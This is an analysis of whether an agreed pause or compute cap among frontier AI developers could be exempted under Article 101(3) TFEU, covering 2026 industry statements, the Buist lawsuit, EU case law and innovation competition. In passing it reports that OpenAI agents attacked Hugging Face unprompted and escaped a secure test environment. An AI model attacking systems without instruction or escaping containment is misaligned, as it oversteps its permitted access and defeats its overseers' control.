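# Would an agreed pause or compute cap on frontier AI eliminate competition under Article 101(3) TFEU?

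## Article 101 and the proposals to slow frontier AI

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is the EU's main rule against agreements that restrict competition. Its first paragraph prohibits them, its second makes them void, and its third exempts any agreement that meets four conditions. The fourth is that the agreement must not let the firms eliminate competition in respect of a substantial part of the products in question. The European Commission, the national competition authorities and the national courts apply the Article, and the Commission can fine a firm up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover for a breach.

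During 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that the industry should improve its models more slowly, and that it would help if rivals did this together. Most of the legal argument that followed was about American antitrust law. But these companies also sell their models in Europe, so an agreement to slow down would have to comply with Article 101 too. Much would depend on the fourth condition of Article 101(3), which rules out agreements that let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question. A deal among most of the leading developers to hold back their products seems at first sight to do that.

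### What Article 101 prohibits and what it exempts

Article 101(1) covers agreements between firms, decisions of trade associations, and concerted practices, meaning coordination that stops short of an agreement. The arrangement must be capable of affecting trade between member states and must have either the object or the effect of restricting competition.

A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by its nature that nobody has to prove its effects. Price fixing is the standard example. In *Cartes Bancaires* (2014), a dispute about the fees of a French bank-card network, the Court of Justice said that judges should consider an agreement's terms, aims, and economic and legal context, and should keep the category narrow. To challenge any other agreement, an authority has to prove its effects by comparing the market under the agreement with the market as it would have been without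 it. This would be very difficult for AI, because someone would have to show which models the developers would have built, and when, if they had not agreed to wait.

An agreement to slow AI down would probably count as a restriction by object. The Treaty's examples of prohibited agreements include those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a promise not to train larger models does at least two of those things on its face. There are precedents for both. In 2008 the Court of Justice ruled on a plan by Irish beef processors, who had far more capacity than they needed, to pay some competitors to leave the market and so cut capacity by about a quarter. The Court held that the plan was a restriction by object and that the processors' good reasons for it could be considered only under the Article 101(3) exemption. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen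 and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although the carmakers had not fixed prices. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel.

The AI companies could reply that courts have little experience of agreements to hold back a product because it may be dangerous, and that under *Cartes Bancaires* they should use the "by object" label sparingly. That argument might work for a mild agreement. It seems unlikely to work for a flat promise to stop training, because in the beef case a respectable motive made no difference to the classification.

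Nor is there much room to argue that safety takes the agreement outside Article 101(1) altogether. EU courts do accept that some restrictive rules escape the prohibition because they serve a legitimate public aim, such as professional ethics. But in the *Superleague* judgment of 2023, about football's governing bodies, the Court of Justice refused that argument to restrictions by object. What remains is the exemption in Article 101(3), and its conditions are these:

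1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in the agreement is indispensable to achieving it.
4. The agreement does not give the parties the "possibility" of eliminating competition for "a substantial part of the products in question".

The four conditions in Article 101(3) are cumulative, so an agreement that fails one of them cannot be exempted. Developers could prove that their agreement averted a disaster and still lose on the fourth condition. But the EU's lower court held in *Matra Hachette* (1994) that any kind of agreement can in principle be exempted. Even a restriction by object can qualify, though the Commission wrote in its general guidelines on the exemption (the 2004 Guidelines) that severe restrictions are unlikely to.

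Under Regulation 1/2003, which has applied since 1 May 2004, whoever alleges a breach must prove the restriction, and firms that want the exemption must prove all four conditions. Before that date, firms notified their agreements to the Commission, which alone could grant an exemption. Now they assess their own agreements and learn whether they were right only if an authority investigates or a customer sues.

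Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, concluded that Europe has no waiver to grant. This is nearly true, but the Commission can still declare, on its own initiative and in the public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, although it went two decades without using this power. It can also answer a novel question in an informal guidance letter, which does not bind a court. Developers who wrote to the Commission could therefore hope for some reassurance, but with less legal certainty than the old exemption gave.

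Article 101 can apply to an agreement made abroad if the parties implement it in the EU, or if it will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect there. It does not apply to conduct that the state compels by law, leaving firms no room to compete, but it can apply to conduct that the state merely permits or encourages.

### Four ways to agree on going slower

"Slowing down AI" can refer to quite different promises. Most concern frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. No developer has published a draft agreement, so the sample clauses here are illustrations.

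A pause is an agreement to stop training or developing models above a stated level, for a time or until some condition is met. For example, the parties might agree that "for six months from signature, no party will train a model intended to surpass the best model it now sells." A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on either the computing capacity a company may use or its training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A typical clause would be "No party will use more than 10^27 FLOP to train any one model." Under a cap, companies can keep developing models, and one that finds a better way to use its allowance can still pull ahead.

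Under a capability ceiling, the parties promise not to build or release models that can do more than a stated level, in general or in one field, regardless of the resources used to build them. For example, they might agree that "No party will build a model that can design and train its successor without human researchers." An agreed release date restricts only when developers can release their models, not their research, as in "No party will release its next frontier model before 1 September." Any form of agreement will bind some developers (the signatories) but not others (the outsiders).

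### What the companies said in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the first offer in June. It published an essay through its research institute on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system that designs and builds its own successor. Claude was by then writing 80% of the company's code, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. Anthropic wrote that the world ought to have the option to slow or pause, and that it expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner". It wanted several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. It also wanted the terms of a pause to set out what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides.

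That is a conditional offer to rivals, and a lawyer responded in print about three weeks later. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) argued that under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, a court could treat a coordinated pause as an output restriction, which American courts ordinarily condemn without considering any justification. The legal risk depends on the design. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal agreement carries the most risk. An arrangement in which each company contracts separately with a shared auditor falls in between, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. (The underlying pausing scheme is Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's.) Commitment, notification, verification and penalties would make a pause work, but they would also prove the agreement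 in court.

Most of this also applies in Europe, except that EU law allows firms to make a safety argument under Article 101(3). Felstead recalls a US case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called the defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Firms that rely on Article 101(3), however, must meet its fourth condition too.

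More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement released on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists among them Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI. They wanted the ability to pause later, but didn't ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

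During the same weeks, the US government also held back some frontier models. Nolan reports that US officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of its model GPT-5.6, and that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. European customers may have waited longer for a better model as a result, but Article 101 did not apply because there was no agreement between rivals.

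Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer without anyone asking them to. His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally and immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing does not mean halting training.

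The second step is the one that matters for competition law. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination was "legally challenging". He suggested that the US government need not take part in the talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Such a waiver would do little in Europe, because it would permit the companies to coordinate without compelling them to, and permission is not a defence under Article 101.

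A competition lawyer might also note Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei is candid here about why companies want to act together. A company that slows down alone normally loses commercial advantage to its competitors, and the agreement would remove that competitive pressure.

The EU's AI Act regulates frontier models directly. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that Amodei never mentions the Act, whose Article 55 has since August 2025 required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents. These duties apply to each developer separately, and none requires a company to agree on a pace with its rivals, so companies could not defend a pacing agreement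 by claiming that the Act compelled it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly replied that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Constantin reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly. Two days after the essay, Altman added that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

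President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption to collaborate. Critics of corporate power also objected. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse.

### The lawsuit

In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, filed on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They claim that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. The plaintiffs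 want to represent paying subscribers across the United States, and they seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

The complaint's evidence is oddly public. Stan writes that every fact in it comes from an executive's public statement or a press report, and it cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with the essay as the offer, the replies as the acceptance, and Lehane's remark as the confirmation. They also argue that by asking in the waiver request whether coordination was legal, the companies showed that they knew it was coordination. The plaintiffs do not say that the safety worries are fake. They object to rivals settling the matter among themselves, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for rules or even an exemption.

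The press coverage, which faded within a week of the filing, includes no report of a ruling or an answer from the companies, so as of early December 2026 the suit is still only a set of allegations. As an American case, it does not bind European authorities, but its theory of the facts would transfer easily enough to a European case.

### What they agreed and what they only endorsed

On 29 September, Trump and six AI firms signed a White House accord on what the administration calls super intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Nor does it provide for a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns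 day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Anthropic also made an individual commitment to give evaluators access, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Constantin describes this as a common commitment that two of the largest labs agreed in public within a day. That may be so, but it covers who may inspect the work and doesn't limit how fast the work goes. Single companies have also paused for their own reasons, which involves no agreement with anyone. Fortune, which ran Associated Press coverage of the complaint the day after it was made as *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), reported a week later that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment.

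By the end of November Amodei had moved towards legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He instead proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic would take its own steps in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks this falls well short and wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, followed by a hard push for an international deal.

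Legislation and solo action are the two routes that mostly avoid the problem of an agreement between rivals. Amodei says a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" for safety regulation (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If the law required a certain amount of caution and the companies agreed among themselves on more, Article 101 would apply to the extra caution because it would be their own choice.

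In the public endorsements of September, nobody named a number, a date or a level of capability. An agreement under Article 101 doesn't have to be signed or binding. Firms need only share an intention to behave in a certain way, and a concerted practice requires less than that. Public statements are weak evidence of either. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court of Justice held that producers had not infringed the rules by announcing their prices publicly, and that parallel conduct proves coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation. But in its 2011 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines replaced, the Commission warned that rivals who answer each other's public announcements may be working towards common terms. An essay and three approving replies in one day somewhat resemble that pattern, but they set out no terms.

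The several weeks of work that Lehane mentioned are more serious because they happened in private. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors can be enough for a concerted practice, and that courts may presume that firms which stay in the market use what they heard there. Nobody outside the three companies knows what their people discussed. A competition authority would have little interest in talks about office space and equipment for evaluators, but it would be concerned if the companies discussed training schedules or release dates.

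## What it means to eliminate competition

Developers who agreed on terms and met the first three conditions would still have to satisfy the fourth. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004) give the fullest official account of that condition. Article 81(3) is now Article 101(3). The Guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission undertook to follow them in its own cases.

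### The words of the condition

The agreement must not give the parties the "possibility" of eliminating competition. The test concerns the parties' power rather than their conduct, so an agreement can fail before any customer has paid more or waited longer for a new model. The developers' sincere intention to start competing again later is not enough on its own to save it. But the Commission calls for a "realistic analysis" of where competitive pressure comes from, so a far-fetched route to monopoly would not count.

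An agreement must do much more to eliminate competition than to restrict it. Only agreements that restrict competition need an exemption, so if every serious restriction amounted to elimination, nobody could use Article 101(3). Hua and Belfield (2021), who tested fourteen proposals for cooperation between AI companies against EU law in *AI & Antitrust*, describe the difference as one of strictness. Under Article 101(1), an authority checks whether the agreement appreciably reduces competition compared with what would have happened without it. Under the fourth condition of Article 101(3), it checks whether the agreement eliminates effective competition. Because the remaining competition must be effective, a single struggling rival with an outdated model would probably not be enough to save the agreement.

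The parties also can't defend an agreement by showing that customers in a small part of the market still have a choice, because the agreement fails if it allows them to eliminate competition for "a substantial part" of the products. Nobody has set a percentage for this, and the Commission warns that its worked examples do not set thresholds. An agreement that ended competition for business customers, for example, could fail even if hobbyists could still choose among many models.

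The last phrase, "the products in question", requires defining a market. Hua and Belfield explain that a market usually includes everything that enough customers regard as interchangeable, and that the test is whether they would switch if the price rose by a small but lasting amount, in the range of 5% to 10%. The definition can greatly affect whether a pause appears to eliminate competition. If, hypothetically, five developers sold 90% of all access to frontier models but only half of all access to language models in general, a pause among them would come close to eliminating competition in the first market but leave a good deal of it in the second. Hua and Belfield add that AI markets are particularly hard to define, because the products change quickly and some of them don't exist yet.

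### What was there before, and what is left

The Commission first considers how much competition there was before the agreement and how much the agreement takes away. The weaker competition already is, the smaller the further reduction needed to eliminate it.

Whether an agreed pause comes near to eliminating competition depends partly on how many developers stay outside it. If two of ten equally strong developers agree to pause for a year, the agreement comes nowhere near elimination, because eight rivals carry on and the two will lose customers if they wait too long. The same agreement between two of only three developers comes much closer, because it leaves one active rival, which has less reason to hurry when no other developer is trying to catch up.

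It isn't obvious which of these the frontier AI industry resembles. Several companies release competing models in quick succession, which looks like intense rivalry. But *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) notes that regulators in Europe and the United States are also investigating whether a few firms are monopolising key parts of the AI industry. If they concluded that competition was already weak, they could more easily find that a pacing agreement eliminated what was left.

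The Commission starts with market shares but also looks at whether the remaining competitors can compete harder and have an incentive to. A rival with 15% of sales and plenty of spare capacity may restrain the parties more than one with 25% that cannot get any more chips. Rivals with higher costs also restrain the parties less.

Under the 2004 Guidelines, an agreement may also eliminate competition if it includes a "maverick", even a small one. A maverick is a firm that keeps disrupting a market in which the others might otherwise compete less hard. This is awkward for AI developers because a pause would do the most good if the fastest and least cautious developer joined it, but that developer's membership would also weigh most heavily against the agreement.

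An agreement also harms competition more when the parties' products are close substitutes than when they serve different needs. If programmers regard two companies' models as the closest alternatives to each other, an agreement between those companies removes more competitive pressure than their combined market share suggests.

The parties can also point to firms that might enter the market later, but they have to name these firms and explain why they exert real pressure now. A general claim that anyone could start an AI company is not enough. The Commission's list of relevant facts includes regulation, the investment an entrant would lose if it failed, the scale it would need to be efficient, whether its technology is at least as good as the incumbents', how the incumbents are likely to respond, whether the industry is growing, and whether anyone has entered on a significant scale before.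 Powerful customers help only if they are likely to bring in a new supplier, not if they can merely negotiate a better deal for themselves.

### Three markets, each with a share of about 70%

In the Commission's best-known illustration, four shipping firms with a combined market share of more than 70% agree to coordinate their schedules and prices. Prices then rise by 30% to 100%. Four other suppliers share the rest of the market, and the largest has about 14%.

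In a competitive market, the four outsiders could charge €1,200 and fill their ships. In the example, they add no significant capacity, nobody new enters, and the four parties lose no significant market share. The Commission concludes that the parties face no real competitive pressure and that their agreement fails the fourth condition. A price rise might have had an innocent cause, such as higher fuel costs, but that would not explain why nobody responded to increases of this size.

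A 70% share, as in this example, does not settle the question. The 2004 Guidelines contain two other examples with shares of about 70%, and the Commission reaches opposite conclusions in them. In one, a brewer with 70% of beer sales through cafés and similar premises signs exclusive five-year contracts with outlets that account for 40% of sales. Its share has been growing, its four rivals are weak and nobody has entered recently, so the Commission thinks the contracts are likely to eliminate competition. In the other, a maker of electrical appliances with 65% of its market sets up a joint venture with a rival that has 5% and a better motor. The Commission expects competition to survive because a large international manufacturer with efficient technology of its own has just entered the market by acquisition.

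For AI, the nearest equivalent to the price rise in the shipping example would be a model that stays the same, at the same price, for longer than it would have under competition. The Commission accepts that lower quality, less variety and less innovation can harm customers just as higher prices can. If developers with 70% of sales held back their new models for a year and kept nearly all their customers, an authority could draw much the same inference as from the freight rates.

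It would be harder to prove, however, because nobody can look up the models that the developers would otherwise have built, as they can last year's freight rates. The developers would also have to assess their agreement before anyone knew how customers and outsiders would react, whereas the shipping example looks back at what happened.

### What the courts have added

The shipping example seems to come from real litigation. In the Trans-Atlantic Agreement of the early 1990s, fifteen shipping lines fixed prices between northern Europe and the United States and agreed to leave part of their ships' capacity unused. The Commission refused to exempt the agreement, and the EU's General Court (then the Court of First Instance) upheld that refusal in *Atlantic Container Line* (T-395/94) in 2002. The agreement somewhat resembles a compute cap, since the lines agreed not to use capacity they already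 had.

In paragraph 330 of that judgment, the court held that eliminating competition, which the fourth condition forbids, is a narrower concept than having or acquiring a dominant position under Article 102 of the Treaty. A firm is dominant when it is strong enough to behave largely as it likes without worrying about competitors or customers. Because elimination is the narrower concept, an agreement could make its members dominant and still qualify for an exemption. The court repeated this the following year in *TACA* (T-191/98), a case about the agreement that replaced the first one.

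Hua and Belfield suggest that a combined market share of roughly 40% to 50% may begin to raise concerns, and they mention a case in which the Commission found British Airways dominant with a share of 39.7%. Signatories with a similar share might have to worry about dominance while still being far from eliminating competition.

The Commission reads Article 101(3) as excluding any agreement that amounts to an abuse of a dominant position. A dominant firm's agreement can still be exempted, and the Commission gives the example of a joint venture in which the firms genuinely combine their assets. But the examples of abuse in Article 102 include "limiting production, markets or technical development to the prejudice of consumers", and several firms can hold a dominant position together. A group of leading developers that agreed to slow technical development might therefore also be accused of abuse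 under Article 102. That article has no exemption like Article 101(3), although the courts allow a firm to argue that its conduct was objectively justified.

The most recent authority on the evidence is *European Superleague* (C-333/21), a 2023 judgment about football. UEFA and FIFA required their prior approval for any new competition between clubs, and threatened clubs and players who took part in one without it. The Court of Justice explained how a national court should decide whether such rules met the fourth condition. The national court should use both figures and evidence of how the market works to assess whether the rules enable the participants to eliminate all effective competition for a substantial part of the products or services. A very high market share can indicate that they do, as one circumstance in an overall assessment. Another relevant circumstance is whether the rules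 close off one form of competition but leave others open.

Firms that want the exemption have to provide "convincing arguments and evidence", a phrase that Hua and Belfield take from *Slovenská sporiteľňa*, a 2013 judgment about Slovak banks. Under *Superleague*, if the firms' case is strong enough to require an answer and the other side doesn't give one, the judge may accept it. To meet the fourth condition, developers would therefore need sales figures, evidence of customers switching, and details of what their remaining rivals can build. Expert testimony about the dangers of AI might help them meet the first condition, but it says little about how much competition is left.

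### Why a large benefit cannot rescue the agreement

The Commission describes the second condition as a "sliding scale": the greater the restriction, the greater the benefits that must reach consumers. The benefits passed on to customers in the market must at least equal the harm to them. Under the fourth condition, no benefit is large enough to make up for an agreement that gives the parties the possibility of eliminating competition.

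One of the Commission's examples helps show how the second and fourth conditions differ. Two tyre manufacturers cooperate and bring out a much safer tyre three years early, but they also gain enough market power to raise prices by 5%. The Commission thinks that customers probably benefit overall, so the agreement meets the second condition. If these were the only two manufacturers, nobody else could enter, and the agreement ended all rivalry between them, it would fail the fourth condition, even though the tyre would be just as safe and save just as many lives.

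The Commission puts rivalry first partly because it predicts that the losses from eliminating competition will eventually outweigh the short-term gains. Once competition has gone, it expects firms to spend money on protecting their position, resources to go to the wrong places, innovation to slow and prices to rise. Its other reason, that protecting the competitive process is the Article's ultimate aim, does not depend on a prediction.

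Hua and Belfield examined the "assist clause" in OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. They concluded that if other developers joined such an arrangement, it would run into a "catch-22", because an agreement that leaves more competition in place is more likely to be lawful but does less to slow a dangerous race. An agreement that ends the race completely achieves its purpose but may well break the law.

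They advise dampening the race significantly while leaving enough competition to satisfy the fourth condition. They expect enough competition to remain anyway because some companies will refuse to join, although these would have to be viable competitors. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. The more closely outsiders trail the signatories, the stronger the legal case and the less useful the pause.

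### Does a dangerous race deserve protection?

This analysis assumes that rivalry is worth having. Someone who fears advanced AI may object that rivalry between AI companies drives them to risk other people's lives, and that competition law should not protect it.

Hua and Belfield describe the fear that the first company to build truly transformative AI stands to gain so much that every company will skimp on safety to get there first. They cite a 2016 mathematical model of such a race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, each team has a level of skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

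For instance, a team with a skill of 0.8 that takes every precaution scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. It loses to a team with a skill of 0.5 and a precaution level of 0.4, which scores 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and whose system has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. In the model, adding teams can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill, and so can letting teams know more about each other's progress.

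In most markets, a company that sells dangerous products loses customers to companies that sell safer ones. In an AI race, much of the harm could fall on people who never bought anything, and a large enough disaster would leave nobody to switch to a safer supplier. The Commission's prediction that short-term gains will give way to long-term losses also looks weaker here, because avoiding a catastrophe is a long-term gain, and it is hard to see how a few years of slow innovation could outweigh that.

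The objectors can find some support in the 2004 Guidelines. The Commission accepts there that a supplier's ban on its distributors selling a dangerous product to certain users may not restrict competition at all if safety objectively requires the ban.

The objection is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 101(3), though. The fourth condition refers to "competition" without limiting it to the beneficial kind, and makes no exception for dangerous products. The safety gained by ending a race already counts under the first two conditions. If it could also satisfy the fourth, that condition would add nothing, since any agreement with large enough benefits would meet it. The example of the dangerous product gives the objection little support, because it involves one supplier and its own distributors and leaves rival suppliers free to compete. The Commission also insists that the need for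 such a restriction be based on objective facts, not the parties' own views.

Hua and Belfield mentioned that an agreement might also fall outside Article 101(1) under *Wouters* (2002), a case about a professional rule for lawyers. The Court of Justice has since held in *Superleague* that the *Wouters* reasoning does not apply to restrictions by object.

The courts have also rejected similar arguments. In *Slovenská sporiteľňa*, three banks agreed to close the accounts of a currency dealer that competed with them. They said the dealer had no licence to operate in Slovakia, so its competition did not deserve protection. The Court of Justice held that this made no difference. Public authorities were responsible for enforcing the licensing rules, and the banks should have complained to them. In *Hilti* (1991), a maker of nail guns claimed it had tried to keep other companies' nails off the market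 because they were unsafe. The General Court held that it is not a dominant firm's job to remove products it considers dangerous, rightly or wrongly, when there are laws and authorities for that purpose.

The banks and Hilti were acting against someone else's product, while AI developers who agreed to a pause would be holding back their own. That makes the developers' motives easier to believe. But the courts were mainly concerned with who should decide which products are too dangerous to sell, and that concern applies to a pause as well.

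A narrower version of the objection is more likely to succeed. Suppose all carmakers agreed not to sell cars without brakes. They would eliminate competition in brakeless cars, but not in a substantial part of the car market, because they would still compete on everything buyers care about. An agreement not to build one clearly dangerous kind of AI might pass this test for the same reason. The argument is weaker for a general pause, because the developers regard the next improvement itself as the danger, and improvement is much of what they compete on. The 2004 Guidelines treat competition in innovation as one of the most important kinds.

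An agreement would also be easier to defend if the law already prohibited the dangerous activity. In the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, the Commission accepts that firms may agree only to comply with precise requirements in a binding international treaty, such as a ban on child labour, even where a state fails to enforce them. Developers cannot rely on this because no treaty prohibits training larger models. The general objection therefore seems to fail as an interpretation of the fourth condition, but it is a better argument for asking legislators to restrict dangerous training themselves.

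### The EU enforcer's view

The EU's top antitrust enforcer believes that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (September 2026). She also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. A senior American official was less definite, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they were a problem.

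The enforcer is Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president for competition. She probably made the remark on 17 September, when she spoke about AI at Fordham's annual conference in New York. That was five days after Amodei's essay and a day before the consumers filed *Buist*. In an extract in the Commission's *Newsroom*, Ribera calls antitrust enforcement "our first line of defence in keeping markets open and contestable". She adds that a key aim has been to stop big technology companies from using their past dominance to gain control of AI.

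Ribera had given a similar warning in Brussels in June, saying that economic, technological and informational power are "increasingly concentrated in the very same few hands" and that AI is accelerating the trend (MLex, 2026). If the risk is that a few companies become too powerful to control, competition is an obvious remedy, because customers can leave a developer they distrust and no single company decides how everyone uses the technology.

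It is much less clear that competition would remedy the risk in the 2016 model, where rivals cut corners because they fear coming second. It could still help if customers valued safety and could tell which AI models were safe, because developers would then compete on safety. Hua and Belfield observe that competition law generally expects races to produce better and safer products. Developers who believe the opposite about AI would have to prove it. Ribera and those who fear a race could both be right, since they are mostly talking about different dangers.

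A speech does not change the law, but the Commission enforces Article 101, and Ribera's department would handle developers' requests for informal guidance letters. Developers would have found more encouragement in the State of the Union address on 16 September. In it, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that the EU would bring AI labs together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace the frontier, as reported in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). If those talks led the labs to agree on a pace, Article 101 would still apply, because an invitation to talk does not compel anyone to slow down. The Commission might be embarrassed to fine companies for an agreement it had encouraged, but their customers could still sue, and a national court could declare the agreement void.

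## How competition in innovation is assessed

Sales figures cover models already on sale, but an agreed pause would mostly hold back models not yet built. An authority applying the fourth condition to a pause would therefore also have to assess innovation competition, which is rivalry to develop new or better products. The Commission's method for this draws on its guidance on research agreements and its merger decisions.

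The Commission wrote neither text with a pause in mind. Its research guidance is for firms that want to do research together, whereas developers who paused would be agreeing not to do some research, so they couldn't claim the lenient treatment that joint research gets. But the Commission's basic questions about who is trying to develop what, and how many of them will still be trying afterwards, fit a pause well enough.

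### Three kinds of research

Chapter 2 of the European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines (*Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101*) covers three situations. The most familiar is research to improve or replace an existing product. An improved version belongs to the same market as the old one, while a replacement meets the same demand but forms a new market, as compact discs did when they replaced vinyl records. The Commission starts from the market for the existing product. It expects harm there only if the parties are strong, entry is difficult and other competitors can't restrain them. With a replacement, it worries that the parties will delay the new product, particularly when firms with power in the existing market are the only ones developing it.

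Other research aims at a product that would create entirely new demand, such as a vaccine against a virus for which no vaccine exists. Nobody has sales yet, so there are no market shares to compare. The Commission instead assesses how the agreement affects the quality and variety of future products, and the speed or level of innovation. It does the same for early innovation efforts, which are not yet closely linked to a specific product and may eventually contribute to several. It accepts that the outcome of such research is especially uncertain.

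Most frontier training belongs to the first situation. The next Claude or GPT model will mostly do the same kinds of work for the same customers, but better. A system that did something no AI product can do today might create new demand. Work on a new way of training neural networks, with no product in mind, would be an early innovation effort. A ban on training any model better than the current best would mainly stop improvements and replacements. Much of the early work would continue, because researchers could still test new methods on small models.

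A model already in training resembles what the Commission calls a pipeline product, one that isn't on sale yet but is developed enough to show which market it will probably enter. Its developer usually knows which service will use the model and who will pay for it. The Commission is more concerned about agreements that affect research on products close to launch than about those that affect early research, and the training runs that a pause would stop are often for models only months from release.

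The market for innovation can also differ from the market for sales. The European Union's *The Role of Innovation in Enforcement Cases* (2023), a note for the OECD, explains that the firms that keep a company's prices down may not be the ones that deter it from cutting product development. For example, a company that sells a cheap model based on last year's methods may keep a leading developer's prices down without giving it any reason to hurry with the next model. The geographic market may be wider too, because research can be global even when sales are not. A laboratory with few European customers could therefore count as a serious rival in innovation.

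These points in the note come from a draft of the Commission's revised Market Definition Notice. The Commission has since adopted the revised notice, according to Irish Legal News' *European Commission adopts revised Market Definition Notice*.

An authority doesn't always need to analyse innovation separately. Under its *Guidelines on the application of Article 101* (2026), which deal with technology licensing, the European Commission will normally look only at existing markets and treat a delayed product as lost potential competition there. It reserves a separate analysis mainly for highly innovative markets with "frequent and significant R&D", where an agreement affects work on new products. Frontier AI fits this description very well.

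### Measuring a firm's strength in research

Under the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, an authority assessing early innovation efforts may need to examine the nature and scope of the work, the objectives of each line of research, the specialisation of the teams and the results of the firms' past efforts. The Guidelines also list R&D spending and the number of patents or patent citations as possible metrics. Spending shows how much effort a firm is making, patents show some of the results, and citations roughly indicate whether others found those results useful.

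These measures can give a very different picture from market shares. When General Electric bought Alstom's gas turbine business in 2015, the Commission found that Alstom's research spending, research staff and test facilities were all larger than its share of sales would suggest, so it treated Alstom as an important competitor in innovation, according to the European Union's note. It also found that without Alstom, the remaining manufacturers would have felt less pressure to invest. This second finding matters for a pause because if some developers stop training, competitors outside the agreement might slow down too.

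Section 2.4.4 of the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines covers the fourth condition in only two sentences. One repeats the condition, and the other requires anyone applying it to consider the agreement's impact on competition in innovation. Neither sets a threshold, so the most useful guidance is in a worked example.

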